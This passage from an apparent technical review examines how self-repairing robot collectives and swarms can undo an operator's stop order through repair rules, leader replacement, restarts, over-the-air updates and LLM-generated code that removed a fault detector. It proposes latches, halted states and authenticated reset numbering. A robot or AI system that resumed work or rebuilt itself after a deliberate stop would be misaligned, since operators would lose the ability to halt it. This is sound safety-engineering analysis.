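Repair begins when a module stops receiving heartbeats from a neighbour. The module creates a distress token, a short message that identifies the failed neighbour and gives its direction. As the token passes from module to module, each recipient adds the step from itself to the sender. For example, if the failed module is one place east of the first module, the token starts as (1, 0, 0). A module one place south of the first adds a step north and gets (1, 1, 0), meaning the failed module is one place east and one place north of it. The modules can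 spread word of the damage this way using only the directions to their neighbours.

Before moving towards the damage, a module must check that its departure would not break the body apart. It may move if it has at most one working neighbour, or if all its working neighbours could still reach one another in two steps without it. A module in a square of four passes because its two neighbours both touch the fourth module. A module in the middle of a straight line fails because its neighbours have no other connection. The test is deliberately cautious and forbids some moves that would leave the body connected. For example, any one module could leave a ring of six without disconnecting the others, but it fails the test because its two neighbours would then be four steps apart.

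When a module passes, it rolls a quarter turn around a neighbour, choosing the roll that takes it furthest toward the nearest damage. If no roll brings it closer, it picks a permitted roll at random. The random moves help modules escape positions where they would otherwise get stuck, and each module records its past moves to avoid shuttling back and forth.

The method was tested in a physics simulation of structures with 10 to 160 spherical modules. Some structures were trees, where each new module joined only one other, and some were dense, where each new module joined every module it touched. Failures disabled 10%, 20% or 30% of the modules, scattered at random or clustered in one place, and always split the structure into separate pieces. Each combination had 500 trials. The table gives results for scattered failures.

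| Structure | Modules | Trials with all survivors reconnected: 10% failed | Same, 30% failed | Average share of survivors in the largest body: 10% failed | Same, 30% failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 | 87% | 45% | 96% | 85% |
| Tree | 80 | 56% | 6% | 98% | 91% |
| Tree | 160 | 37% | 1% | 98% | 93% |
| Dense | 10 | 85% | 51% | 96% | 85% |
| Dense | 80 | 45% | 3% | 97% | 84% |
| Dense | 160 | 25% | 0% | 98% | 88% |

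Repair looks much more successful when measured by the size of the largest connected piece than by how often all the survivors reconnect. When 30% of a 160-module tree fails, 112 modules survive. The largest piece holds about 29 of them immediately after the damage and about 104 after the repair. A spacecraft could probably do a good deal with 104 connected modules, but all 112 end up in one body in only 1% of trials. Larger structures break into more pieces, and one stray piece is enough to prevent full reconnection. The last pieces are often too far apart for any local move to connect them.

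Full reconnection is the more relevant measure for stopping, because a stop order that travels only through the links between modules would miss the eight that are disconnected, which may still have power and working motors. With 20% of a 160-module tree disabled, full reconnection succeeded in 38% of trials when the failures were clustered, but only 10% when they were scattered.

The distress tokens improve these results only modestly. When the modules chose their moves at random instead of towards the damage, the rate of full reconnection fell from 38% to 33% for trees and from 33% to 27% for dense structures. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting modules move around safely until pieces happen to meet.

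### Budgets that end a repair

The stress-sharing method limits how long a repair can last. Each module starts with a budget of five moves and 50 rounds of forwarding tokens. Each roll uses one move, and each time a module passes on a token instead of moving, it uses one round. The phase ends when every module has used up its budget or has nothing left to do.

These limits cap the total number of moves in a repair. In the example with 112 survivors, the modules can make at most 560 moves, though the average in the simulations was 99. Because of this cap, the repair ends by itself even if it has failed, so a few stranded modules don't keep searching indefinitely for a body they cannot reach.

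But the budgets apply to a single phase. If each new failure started another phase with fresh budgets, a structure whose modules kept failing could go on moving for a long time. Designers who want a firm limit would need a budget for the whole mission or a rule about when modules may renew their budgets. A real spacecraft would also have difficulty detecting when a phase was over, since each module has information only about its own surroundings.

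In an optional second phase, each displaced module reverses its recorded moves, latest first, to help restore the original shape. It skips any move that depended on a neighbour that has since failed. Each module has at most five moves to undo, so this phase also ends on its own. It improved the match with the original shape by less than one percentage point on average, because many displaced modules had become essential links in the repaired body and the safety test prevented them from moving.

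### Machines that shed and absorb parts

Repair by replacement has also worked on physical modular robots, though a person controlled them. In the Columbia University project *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots that can discard broken parts and take in parts from their surroundings or other robots. The basic part is the Truss Link, a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. Three links can form a triangle, and six can form a tetrahedron, which can pick up a seventh link and use it as a walking stick.

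When a link's battery falls below a critical level, its program makes it contract fully and draw in its magnets so that it drops off the body. The link has to do this while it still has enough charge. In the replacement experiment, a tetrahedron with a walking stick first attached itself to a fresh link lying on a slope. The old stick then detached itself and rolled away. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the new link and was using it to walk a little over six minutes after the start.

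Wyder and colleagues let three kinds of structure crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge so that the impact broke their magnetic connections. All three recovered their shape at least once, but several attempts failed, and some links rolled out of reach. The links were undamaged, so the experiment tested reassembly but not replacement.

An operator controlled the links by keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The low-battery response can trigger removal automatically, but a person directed the search for a new part and decided when the repair was finished. This human control makes the current system easy to interrupt, but it also means that the experiments show what the hardware can do and provide little evidence about how an autonomous version would start or end a repair. Wyder and colleagues plan to develop decentralised control, and a system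 controlled that way could treat a halted robot nearby as a supply of parts.

### Bodies that keep moving in pieces

A modular robot can also survive damage without repair. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built walking robots from up to five modules, each with its own battery, motor, sensors and computer. Each module can roll, turn and jump on its own. Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026) quotes Sam Kriegman, who leads the work at Northwestern University, as saying cutting one of these robots in half produces two robots.

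Yu and colleagues prepared a five-module walker for damage by first training separate controllers in simulation for the intact body and for bodies missing one limb, both hind limbs or all but one module. They then trained a single controller to imitate all of these. It receives no information about which modules are missing and has to infer the damage from how the body responds to its commands. They tested it on the physical robot with one hind limb removed, with both removed and with only one module left, cutting at places not used in training. In all three cases the robot moved further forward than it did with its original controller.

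The controller in this design adjusts to damage continuously without ever determining that a module is gone, and it keeps sending motor commands to severed modules and receiving their sensor data. The design therefore has no repair signal and no separate repair process to end. An operator who tried to disable such a robot by breaking it up could face several moving machines instead of one.

Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) adds that a lost leg can roll home and rejoin its team. A single module can roll home, but it needs help to rejoin because people fasten the modules together with nuts and bolts. Yu and colleagues state that the robots cannot yet attach modules or repair their own bodies. The tested robots received their commands over WiFi from a separate computer, which gives an operator one obvious place to intervene. That could change,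 because the basic walking controllers are in principle small enough to run on a module.

### Withdrawing robots before they fail

The methods described so far respond to failures that have already happened. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe tested predictive maintenance, in which a robot that shows signs of wear returns to base while it still can. The study simulated the item-collecting robots described earlier. Dirt and wear gradually degraded their motors and sensors, at a different rate for each robot.

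Power consumption gives an early warning because a worn motor can at first maintain its speed by drawing more power. In O'Keeffe's model, a motor in perfect condition draws 75% of its maximum power. When its condition falls to 0.7 on a scale from 1 to 0, it draws about 98% but still reaches 88% of its top speed. Below 0.7, the motor can draw almost no extra power, so the robot slows down quickly.

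The detection program scores patterns in each robot's speed, turning rate and power consumption. A pattern's score rises if it recurs in that robot's recent behaviour, and rises faster if it resembles a known fault. The score falls if other robots behave the same way. Once the score passes a set level, the program classifies the robot as faulty. To detect sensor faults, the program looks for cases where one robot can locate a neighbour that cannot locate it in return, a sign that the neighbour's sensing range has shrunk.

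O'Keeffe compared two responses to a detected fault. In the predictive scheme, the robot drives back to base for servicing or replacement. In the reactive scheme, it shuts down in place and a new robot leaves the base. The table shows how many more or fewer items the predictive scheme collected when the robots knew their own positions. The last column compares it with a reactive scheme that had a perfect detector and the best possible shutdown threshold.

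| Arena | Robots | Predictive against reactive, same detector | Predictive against the best reactive scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | +64% | −6% |
| Open | 10 | +110% | −3% |
| Open | 20 | +137% | +6% |
| Corridors | 5 | +76% | −16% |
| Corridors | 10 | +65% | −1% |
| Corridors | 20 | +96% | +20% |

The large gains in the third column depend heavily on the detector. It identifies motor faults at a median condition of 0.63, which is a good time to send a robot home but too early to abandon it. The predictive scheme collected about as many items as the best reactive one in most cases. Its clearer advantage is bringing robots back for repair instead of leaving them as obstacles.

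When five robots in the open arena had to find their way by staying in contact with one another, the predictive scheme collected 60% fewer items than the reactive scheme with the same detector. Five robots were too few to cover the area, and they tended to get stuck at the limits of their range. A robot that fails on the way home also remains stranded, and in the predictive scheme no other robot comes to replace it.

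A robot withdraws when it shows signs of wear and continues until it reaches the base. The cycle of withdrawal and replacement has no built-in end, and in the simulations it stopped only because each run ended after 15 minutes. A complete stop would therefore have to include the robots waiting at the base as well as those in the field, or replacements could set out after the others had halted.

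## How a stopped robot stays stopped

A robot halted on purpose can stop sending signals, just as a broken one can. If an operator halts most of a self-repairing collective, the remaining robots may therefore start moving around the halted ones and replacing them.

In the 100-robot example, suppose a stop order reaches 95 robots, which cut their motors and radios, but doesn't reach the other five. If the robots send ten heartbeats a second and count eight misses as a failure, those five will classify every halted neighbour as failed 0.8 seconds later. Their repair rule determines what they do next.

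### What the five missed robots do

If the rule is to leave silent robots behind, the five steer around the other 95 and keep working until the task ends or their batteries run out. A base that replaces every failed robot would make this worse, since it could send up to 95 new robots into the area the operator was trying to clear.

In the joined bodies built by Mathews and colleagues, if five scattered robots missed a stop order, each would detach from its silent parent robot and become an independent one-robot body. They could then merge and, if their rules called for the original shape, start recruiting spares. Mathews and colleagues describe complete disassembly, followed by building a new shape from scratch, as the simplest fallback after a fault. After a partial stop, that fallback would free every robot that had missed the order.

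In *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft*, modules migrate towards the silent area, but a module may detach from a neighbour only if it stays attached to at least one other working module. A module that missed the stop command therefore stays where it is if all its neighbours have halted. Modules that missed the command and touch one another can still roll towards the halted ones, and a single dead relay could easily leave such a cluster. With a budget of five moves each, a cluster of five would make at most 25 moves in a repair phase.

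None of these rules uses the timing of the silence. If robots run for eight hours on average before failing, the chance that three particular neighbours fail independently within the same second is about 4 in 100 trillion. A stop order, a jammer or a fault in the listening robot's own receiver is far more likely, and halting seems reasonable in all three cases. HashiCorp's *Making Gossip More Robust with Lifeguard* describes a related idea already used in software for computer clusters. An overloaded computer can wrongly report healthy ones as failed, so a member that detects signs of trouble in itself can limit its effect on the others. But a robot that halted whenever several neighbours fell silent together would also halt whenever its own radio died, and the collective would lose a robot that could have kept working.

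### Why a self-stabilising system leaves a halt

The conflict also appears in the theory of fault-tolerant computing. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, Dijkstra (1974) considered a network of simple machines, each of which can read only its own state and those of its neighbours. A machine holds a "privilege" when those states allow it to change its own state, which is called a move. The designer decides which states of the whole system are legitimate. The system is self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever its starting state and the order of the moves, and if at least one machine always holds a privilege.

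Dijkstra's first solution arranges the machines in a ring, each holding a number. One is called the bottom machine. Every other machine copies its left neighbour's number if the two differ. The bottom machine adds one to its own number if the two are equal, going back to zero after the highest value. A machine has a privilege when its rule allows it to move, and a permitted state has exactly one privilege. With three machines and the numbers 0 to 3, a ring that starts at (0, 0, 0), with the bottom machine listed first, goes to (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1), and the bottom machine moves again. A fault might leave the ring at (0, 2, 1), where two machines have privileges. If the middle machine moves, that single move repairs the ring by changing it to (0, 0, 1), which has one privilege.

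This ring can never stop. The two ordinary machines are both idle only when all the numbers are equal, and the bottom machine must then move. Dijkstra's definition requires that at least one machine can move in every permitted state, and that some sequence of moves leads from each permitted state to every other.

A move in this sense is a change of stored data, so a robot with locked brakes can still make one. A latched stop is harder to reconcile with the requirement that every permitted state be reachable from every other, because the robots would need a route from "halted" back to "working". The operator's console could count as one of the machines, and the reset could be a move that only the console can make. But if the definition covers only the robots, they must be able to restart themselves.

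Gouda and Multari (1991) reached a similar result for protocols in which machines exchange messages. They showed that a stabilising protocol never terminates and must include timeout actions, steps a machine takes when an expected message fails to arrive. In a robot collective, a deliberate halt can trigger these timeouts.

A state diagram shows what a robot's program needs. The states are in capitals, and each arrow is labeled with the event that causes the change.

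```
Without a halted state
  WORKING    -- neighbour falls silent -->  REPAIRING
  REPAIRING  -- repair finished --------->  WORKING

With a halted state
  WORKING    -- neighbour falls silent -->  REPAIRING
  REPAIRING  -- repair finished --------->  WORKING
  WORKING    -- stop order -------------->  HALTED
  REPAIRING  -- stop order -------------->  HALTED
  HALTED     -- authorised reset -------->  READY
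  READY      -- start command ----------->  WORKING
```

The upper diagram has no arrow for a stop order. An operator can still cut a robot's power, but its neighbours detect only silence and begin a repair. In the lower diagram, only an authorised reset takes a robot out of HALTED. Silence, timeouts, repair messages and reboots leave it there. The reset leads to READY rather than WORKING because, under the ISO rules for emergency stops, a reset must not itself start the machine.

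Later definitions of self-stabilisation usually require only that the system reach a permitted state and then remain in permitted states, so the designer can make "all robots halted" one of them. The system must then leave the mixture of 95 halted and five working robots, and its rules determine whether it moves towards all halted or all working. Ordinary repair rules classify the five as the healthy remainder and move the system towards all working, so the designer has to add a rule that makes the halt spread instead.

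Even that rule cannot preserve the stop if a fault erases the record of it from all 100 robots. The collective would then be in the same state as one that nobody had ever stopped, and no rule that depends only on the present state could restore the stop. At least some of the record must therefore be kept where the fault cannot reach it.

Checking tools can also report a deliberate halt as a deadlock, in which robots block one another permanently. *Cooperation of Multiple Autonomous Robots and Analysis of Their Swarm Behavior* (2019) notes that the usual test for deadlock checks whether every state has a next state. A halted collective fails this test if its model leaves out the operator's reset. The paper's method marks the actions that end a robot's activity on purpose, so the software can distinguish an intended stop from a deadlock.

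### Telling a stop from a failure

One remedy is the "halted" signal proposed earlier, which lets neighbours distinguish a robot stopped by order from one that has failed. Constellation's *Autonomous Operation* documents a working system that makes a similar distinction, though for laboratory instruments rather than robots. Constellation has no central server. Each instrument's control program, called a satellite, sends heartbeats that contain its current state and flags for how other satellites should react to trouble, with an extra heartbeat as soon as its state changes. By default, the others interrupt their work and enter a state called SAFE if a satellite falls silent or reports an error, but only log the event if it announces an orderly departure.

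A self-repairing collective responds to unexplained silence by repairing, unlike Constellation, which stops. The heartbeat protocol that Mathews and colleagues cite, from *Accelerated Heartbeat Protocols* (Gouda and McGuire, 1998), was also designed for stopping, so that when one process in a program terminates or fails, the remaining processes terminate too. *Formal specification and analysis of Accelerated Heartbeat Protocols* (Atif and Mousavi, 2010) used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states, and found cases in which the protocols broke basic requirements. The paper's corrected versions passed the same checks.

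If every robot stopped whenever one went silent, the collective would get little done. If each of 100 robots runs for eight hours on average before failing, one fails about every five minutes, and each failure would halt the other 99. Self-repairing robots therefore need the "stopped by order" status so that they can respond to real failures without undoing a stop.

Sending the status uses power and radio time for as long as the stop lasts. If every robot sends heartbeats to every other, 100 robots exchange 9,900 messages per interval. Constellation recommends lengthening the interval roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of members. Starting from 100 milliseconds, that gives about one second for 100 members. Since a receiver normally allows three missed intervals, it would take about three seconds to classify a silent member as unavailable. A drone flying at 8 metres per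 second covers 24 metres in that time. A robot that halts on purpose and still has a working radio avoids this delay by sending the extra heartbeat.

A single announcement before shutting down would need less communication. *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (2021) proposes a similar method for robots that must keep an unbroken chain. A robot that may be about to withdraw turns on a light, and the robots behind it stop following it. But neighbours can miss a single radio announcement. At the 7% loss rate that Preiss and colleagues measured, a working robot with six halting neighbours has a 35% chance of missing at least one announcement and starting an unnecessary repair.

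Some published swarms give waiting or halted robots their own state. In *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (2024), robots travelling in a chain enter a "wait" state when they receive a stop broadcast, and leave it only when their parent robot signals them to move. A neighbouring robot can therefore release the stop. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lets a person halt a robot that herds a simulated flock, but the next command of any kind sets it moving again. Even while halted, the robot may still cause nearby members of the flock to move away. No published self-repairing collective appears to have a "stopped by order" status that its repair rules account for.

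Once robots can recognise the status, they can suspend repair whenever they receive it. This would prevent the five missed robots from replacing or rejoining the other 95, though it would not halt the five. It would also delay repairs to robots that are actually broken. If a module broke while holding up part of a halted body, for example, its neighbours would not repair or replace it until someone reset the stop.

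A stronger rule would make the five halt as well. *RT-ByzCast* (2018), a message protocol for networks in which some computers may be faulty or malicious, shows one way to do this. Each process sends signed heartbeats, and the other processes add their signatures and send them back. In a network of 3f + 1 processes, where f is the number of faulty processes it must tolerate, a process shuts itself down if it does not collect 2f + 1 signatures within a set time. For 100 robots, f is 33 and each robot needs 67 signatures, including its own. Each of the five missed robots could collect at most five, so all five would shut down.

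The same rule would halt the entire collective after 34 real failures, which limits how much damage the collective could survive. The rule also works only if halted robots stop signing. If the 95 halted robots kept their radios on and signed as usual, the other five would collect enough signatures to keep going.

### "Halt" as the heartbeat's fault instruction

In the robot bodies that Mathews and colleagues describe, part of each heartbeat specifies the response to a fault. That part could carry a stop instruction, but the team used it for repair and reported no case in which the instruction was to halt. The following design is an inference from their description.

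In normal work, the instruction for missing heartbeats would be "repair". On receiving a stop order, the brain robot would change it to "halt", repeat the change in enough heartbeats to reach every robot, and only then stop sending heartbeats. The other robots would detect the missing heartbeats and halt where they were, still joined together. This would require little new hardware, and a robot that had received the change would still halt if it lost contact immediately afterwards.

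A robot that missed the last few heartbeats would still have the old instruction, "repair". When its parent stopped sending heartbeats, it would detach, become a brain robot and send "repair" to every robot below it in the tree. The original brain robot would therefore have to wait for the whole body to confirm the new instruction before it stopped sending heartbeats. The acknowledgements that robots send to their parents would need an extra field reporting that all the robots below the sender had also received the new instruction.

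Making "halt" the permanent instruction would avoid the problem of old instructions, but then any failure would stop the body and prevent it from repairing itself. A compromise might be to allow repair only for a limited time after the last heartbeat from the operator's side, so that the heartbeat acts as a permission signal.

### Restarts, newcomers and updates

A robot that keeps its stop status only in working memory loses that status when it reboots, so software that restarts robots automatically could undo a stop. A hardware latch, such as a relay that stays open until someone resets it, survives both a reboot and a flat battery. Non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, also preserves the stop status and needs fewer parts, but the program must check it before turning on the motors. Ding and colleagues latched the stop of a single humanoid robot, but no published self-repairing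 collective appears to have such a latch on every member.

A simpler rule is for every robot to start up halted. According to Constellation's *Satellite Implementation Guidelines*, a satellite in the SAFE state can return to operation only through an "initialize" command, followed by "launch" and "start" commands before it takes data again. A newly started satellite program is also idle and needs the same three commands, as Constellation's *The Satellite* explains, so a restart does not put the instrument back to work. Under this rule, robots would lose automatic recovery, and one that crashed at night would stay idle until a person or an authorised system started it.

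Newcomers and replacement robots also need to learn about a stop that happened before they arrived. *Buzz* (2015), a programming language for swarms, already has a suitable mechanism called "virtual stigmergy", a table of shared values that every robot keeps a copy of. Each entry has a version number, and a robot that receives a newer version stores it and passes it on. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) used such a table to share information among robots caught in traffic jams, and noted that the entries could spread even when the robots were barely moving. A stop status could presumably spread the same way among halted robots, provided their radios stayed on.

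But a newcomer may get the right answer from the table too late. When a Buzz robot reads an entry, it gets its own stored value immediately and a newer one only after its neighbours respond. *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) describes the guarantee as eventual consistency, meaning the copies come to agree after an unspecified time. A newcomer should therefore stay halted until it receives a current status from outside, and treat the lack of an answer as a stop. As a result, a replacement robot could not start work where there is no radio contact.

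Software updates can undo a stop if they replace the program that enforces it. MIST Lab's *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms* describes updates that spread over the air during a mission, with the robots using Buzz to agree on one version of the code. Its example program lets the robots proceed only when the number that have checked in equals the size of the swarm. In a swarm of 100, if 95 halted robots could not check in, the other five would wait. But if the halted robots did take part, they might install a version with no halted state.

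Recovery from a bad update raises a similar problem. Brown and Sreenan's *Software Update Recovery for Wireless Sensor Networks* uses loss of control as the signal that an update has failed and the device should recover, so that a faulty update cannot permanently lock out the operator. But if a halted robot turned off its radio, this mechanism might treat the silence as a failed update and restart the robot. Placing the latch on a separate circuit that updates cannot write to would prevent both problems, but engineers would then have to collect all 100 robots to fix a fault in that circuit.

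A limited repair budget, like the one in the stress-sharing method, would at least restrict what the five missed robots could do if the other remedies failed. At a base that sends out replacements, a limit of five per hour would reduce a mistaken dispatch of 95 robots to five in the first hour, giving the operator time to notice. The limit would also slow recovery from a real disaster, when the collective would need many replacements at once.

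### When a false stop spreads

A status that spreads from robot to robot can also halt a healthy collective by mistake. *Decentralized Collision-Free Control of Multiple Robots in 2D and 3D Spaces* (2017) describes a search method in which a robot that judges the search complete broadcasts a stop signal, and all the robots stop searching. One robot's wrong judgement would end the whole search early. If each robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of sending a false stop, a collective of 100 would halt about once every 100 days, and a collective of 1,000 about once every ten days.

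It helps to distinguish a report about one robot, such as "Robot 17 has halted", from an operator's command, such as "all robots halt under order 42". Neighbours that receive only the report could suspend repair around robot 17 and continue working. A false report would then affect a small area, and robot 17 could correct it.

Computer clusters handle false reports of failure in a similar way. In *SWIM*, by Das, Gupta and Motivala, news about a group's members spreads from member to member, and a suspected member has a fixed time to deny that it has failed. HashiCorp's version starts with a longer wait and shortens it as other members independently confirm the suspicion. Robots could apply the same rule to reports of failure, but no robot should be able to override the operator's command by announcing that it is still working.

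Numbering the commands lets robots ignore many stale ones. If order 42 is a stop and order 43 resets it, a robot that has received neither halts when it hears order 42 from another robot, then becomes ready again when it hears order 43. A robot that already has order 43 ignores order 42, so a robot that missed the reset cannot freeze it.

The operator, not the robots, must assign the version numbers. In Buzz, version numbers are Lamport clocks, counters that rise with each change and don't track the time of day. If a group that had lost contact changed a shared entry to "run" several times, its version might reach 45. When the group met robots halted under version 42, its "run" would replace their "stop", even if the operator had sent the stop later. Buzz also settles conflicts between simultaneous changes in favour of the robot with the highest identity number, unless the programmer supplies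 another rule. For a stop entry, the programmer should supply a rule that "stop" always wins.

Corrupted order numbers can cause longer freezes. If a fault attached the largest possible number to a false stop, no later reset could outrank it. Robots would need to reject any order number that the operator had not authenticated, and the operator would need a way to restart the numbering.

Giving the status an expiry time would end a false freeze automatically, but it would also end a real stop, so expiry suits reports better than latches. A working robot might suspend repair for ten seconds after a neighbour's last "halted" message, while the halted robot stayed latched indefinitely. During a long stop, however, the halted robots' batteries would run out and their messages would stop. A working robot that had missed the order would then begin the repair that the messages had prevented, so expiry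 is safe only if the operator finds every such robot before the messages stop.

An authorised reset should release only the stop order it names. If a technician has pressed the button on robot 17 to work on it, a radio reset of order 42 should leave robot 17 halted. Requiring a person to reset every robot by hand would be safer, but at 30 seconds each, 100 robots would take 50 minutes. A radio reset to the READY state, followed by a separate start command, would be much quicker and would give the operator time to check that people had left the area.

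## How a stop order travels from robot to robot

A latch keeps a robot halted, but the stop order has to reach the robot first. The operator's transmitter may be in range of only a few robots, which then have to pass the order on. The control structure largely determines how far and how quickly the order spreads.

### Where the order enters

With a fixed central controller, the operator gives the order to the controller, which can send it to every robot in one step. A flat swarm has no ranks, so the operator can give the order to any robot, and neighbours repeat it to one another. In a temporary hierarchy, the robots choose a brain robot themselves and receive its instructions through a tree of parent and child robots, but another robot can take over as brain at any time. If the operator knows which robot is the brain, it is the natural one to give the order to.

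*Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) compared all three structures in simulation. Eight small wheeled robots had to visit every part of an arena 4 metres square. In the central version, one drone saw the whole arena and directed the robots. In the hierarchical version, three drones with narrower views shared this job, with one acting as the brain. In the flat versions, the robots wandered at random, either without drones or with drones that told them to leave crowded areas.

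The central and hierarchical groups covered practically the whole arena, while the flat ones covered about 92% and took roughly twice as long. When half the wheeled robots failed, the flat groups covered more, about 80% against 60%, but only because they searched for longer. They had no real advantage over the same length of time. This weakens one argument for flat control and favors designs that are easier to stop, since a central controller is the easiest place to give an order.

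However, Jamshidpey and colleagues never disabled a drone, which would have removed that entry point. In the hierarchical version, wheeled robots that lost contact with the drones went back to wandering at random, so switching off the drones would have set them wandering. The robots that wandered alone exchanged no messages, so an order given to one would not have reached the others.

A decentralised control program can also run on central hardware. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes three groups of robots that performed in public. In one group, each robot had its own copy of the program, but all the copies ran on a ground station that radioed position commands to the robots. In the other two, each robot broadcast its state on a shared channel that every other robot could receive, so a stop order sent on that channel would need only one hop. Delays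 and losses were not measured systematically. All three groups used the 2.4 GHz band, where one source of interference could affect every link.

The structure may change during a mission. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose collectives that begin under a central planner and switch to swarm behaviour when the planner is too slow, the group breaks up or the operator is unavailable. Robots would also reject central authority if they received suspicious orders. A sudden command to abandon the mission might look suspicious, so these robots would need a stop order that they accept in either mode. Zhou and Hunt warn that neither mode's guarantees hold if only some robots have switched. They have simulated only switches caused by an overloaded planner.

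### How robots form a temporary hierarchy

Mathews and colleagues had developed the brain-robot idea for joined bodies. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) applied it to separate robots in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*. Their Self-organizing Nervous System, or SoNS, ran on small wheeled robots and quadcopters. Two robots could exchange messages only if one could see the other. The wheeled robots used no sensors of their own and relied on what the quadcopters above them saw.

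Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one. It holds a map of the group it should build, with the links between robots and their relative positions. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other. They compare a measure of quality, such as the number of robots in each group, and the brain of the lower-quality group becomes a child in the other. They break ties at random. A robot that accepts a parent gives that parent authority over its movements.

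The brain then divides its map and gives each child the part that the child must build below itself. The children recruit robots of their own and divide their parts in the same way. Sensor information travels up the tree and instructions travel down, and each robot deals directly only with its parent and children. Control can also be looser than this, because a robot told to move in one direction may steer around a small obstacle on its own.

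A parent withdraws its authority over a child by breaking their link or handing the child to another parent. To split a group, the brain removes a child from its map and breaks the link. The child then becomes the brain of a new group made up of the robots below it. If a disturbance breaks a link, the former child also becomes a brain. It returns to its initial settings and sends new instructions to its own children.

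Zhu and colleagues tested splitting and merging in a search for a missing robot. A brain sent out part of its group as a rescue party, which followed landmarks along a barrier, found the isolated robot and absorbed it. The party then went back and merged with the robots that had waited. This worked in every trial. The researchers ran each of their five missions at least five times with real robots, using up to 12, and many more times in simulation.

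### Failure and scaling tests

The largest simulations had 200 wheeled robots and 50 drones, which had to organise themselves into one group. With 125 robots or fewer, all trials succeeded within 500 seconds. Between 125 and 220 robots, about 5% of trials ran out of time, even though the time limit grew with the group, and between 220 and 250, about 20% did. An order given to one brain while a large collective is still assembling would not reach any robot that belongs to another group.

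In the tests of single failures, Zhu and colleagues disabled real robots, including the brain, by remote control. Another robot in the group took over at once, and when the team placed a new robot in the arena, the group recruited it to fill the gap. The team also ran five trials with no replacements. When wheeled robots failed, the others stayed connected and finished the mission. When a quadcopter failed, some of the wheeled robots below it lost their connection to the group, and the rest carried on without them.

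A simulated group of 65 robots survived much heavier losses. Each robot, including the brain, had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing, and in all 100 trials the robots that could still move reorganised and continued. When all communication was cut for 30 seconds, the group re-formed each time and continued its mission, leaving behind at most three robots. A stop order issued through the brain would not reach those robots.

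### Why disabling the brain robot is not a stop

When a SoNS brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same mission goals. An operator who shuts down the brain of a 100-robot collective therefore stops only one robot and loses the best robot to give an order to. If the operator then shuts down the replacement, another robot takes over.

Giving the brain a stop order before shutting it down may not help if the robots treat the order as one more mission instruction. A robot that loses its parent goes back to its starting settings, which include the original mission. A latch on each robot would prevent it from resuming that mission.

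Mergers create a similar risk. In one version of SoNS, robots choose a leader by comparing randomly drawn ranks, and a robot that loses its parent draws a new one. Suppose 99 robots have halted without latches and their brain has the highest rank. A stray robot that missed the order has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a higher rank, and could then take charge of all 99. If the larger group always leads, a single stray cannot do this, but a moving group of 60 could absorb a halted group of 40 and set it to work.

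### Giving the order through the brain

While the tree is intact, an order given to the brain can reach the whole group. In one SoNS mission, the robots swept along a passage and stopped when they detected an object marking the end. All the trials succeeded, but this stop was the planned end of a task, and the team did not test a latch or an operator's stop order.

In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) sent new code through the tree. Their robots had no program for avoiding obstacles. When they got stuck, the brain requested new code from DeepSeek R1, a large language model, and sent it to its neighbours, which installed it and passed it on. The method worked in a demonstration with six real robots and in 17 of 20 simulated trials with 34 robots. In the other three, the new code removed the brain's mechanism for detecting stuck robots, and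 the group left some of them behind. An update sent this way could also delete the robots' stop function.

The content of the order matters too, because setting a robot's speed to zero may not stop it. A SoNS robot adds up three velocities:

velocity = formation term + local term + group term

The formation term moves the robot to its place relative to its parent, the local term steers it towards or away from nearby objects, and the group term applies instructions shared across the group. If a stop order sets only the group term to zero, the robot can still drive to its place or dodge an obstacle, so the order has to override the sum of all three terms.

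The operator may also give the order to the wrong robot. Each robot stores the identity of its brain, but news of a change travels one hop per time step, which lasts 0.2 seconds in the simulator. A robot 20 hops from the new brain therefore stores the old brain's identity for about four seconds after the change. Letting any robot accept the order and forward it along every link except the one it arrived on would be safer. SoNS already spreads the group term this way.

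A tree has only one route to each robot, so one faulty relay can block the order for every robot below it. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) adds a backup route between each robot and the leader. Every robot keeps a score for reaching the leader, based on the number of hops and the congestion on the route. It chooses as its backup parent the neighbour that gives it the lowest total score, and these choices together form a complete route. If the information arriving by the two routes differs too much, the robot switches to the backup until the fault clears.

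Oğuz and colleagues tested this on formations of 20 robots that exchanged position data. A robot should halt if a stop order arrives by either route, without waiting to work out which route is faulty.

### How long the relay takes

If every message gets through at the first attempt, the time an order needs to reach the last robot is

relay delay = number of hops to the farthest robot × time per hop

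In a related formula for the joined robots, Mathews and colleagues calculate the worst-case reaction time as twice the longest path from the brain, multiplied by 100 milliseconds. The path is doubled because a robot at the edge may detect something, report it to the brain and wait for a command to come back. Their ten-robot body had a longest path of five, so its worst-case reaction time was one second. A stop order issued at the brain only has to travel outward, so it would take half a second.

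The shape of the body matters more than the number of robots. In a chain of 100 with the brain at one end, the order needs 99 hops, or 9.9 seconds. With the brain in the middle, it needs 50 hops and 5 seconds. The most compact arrangement of round robots is a hexagonal cluster around the brain, with six robots in the first ring, 12 in the second, 18 in the third and so on. The number of robots within r hops is then

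1 + 3r(r + 1)

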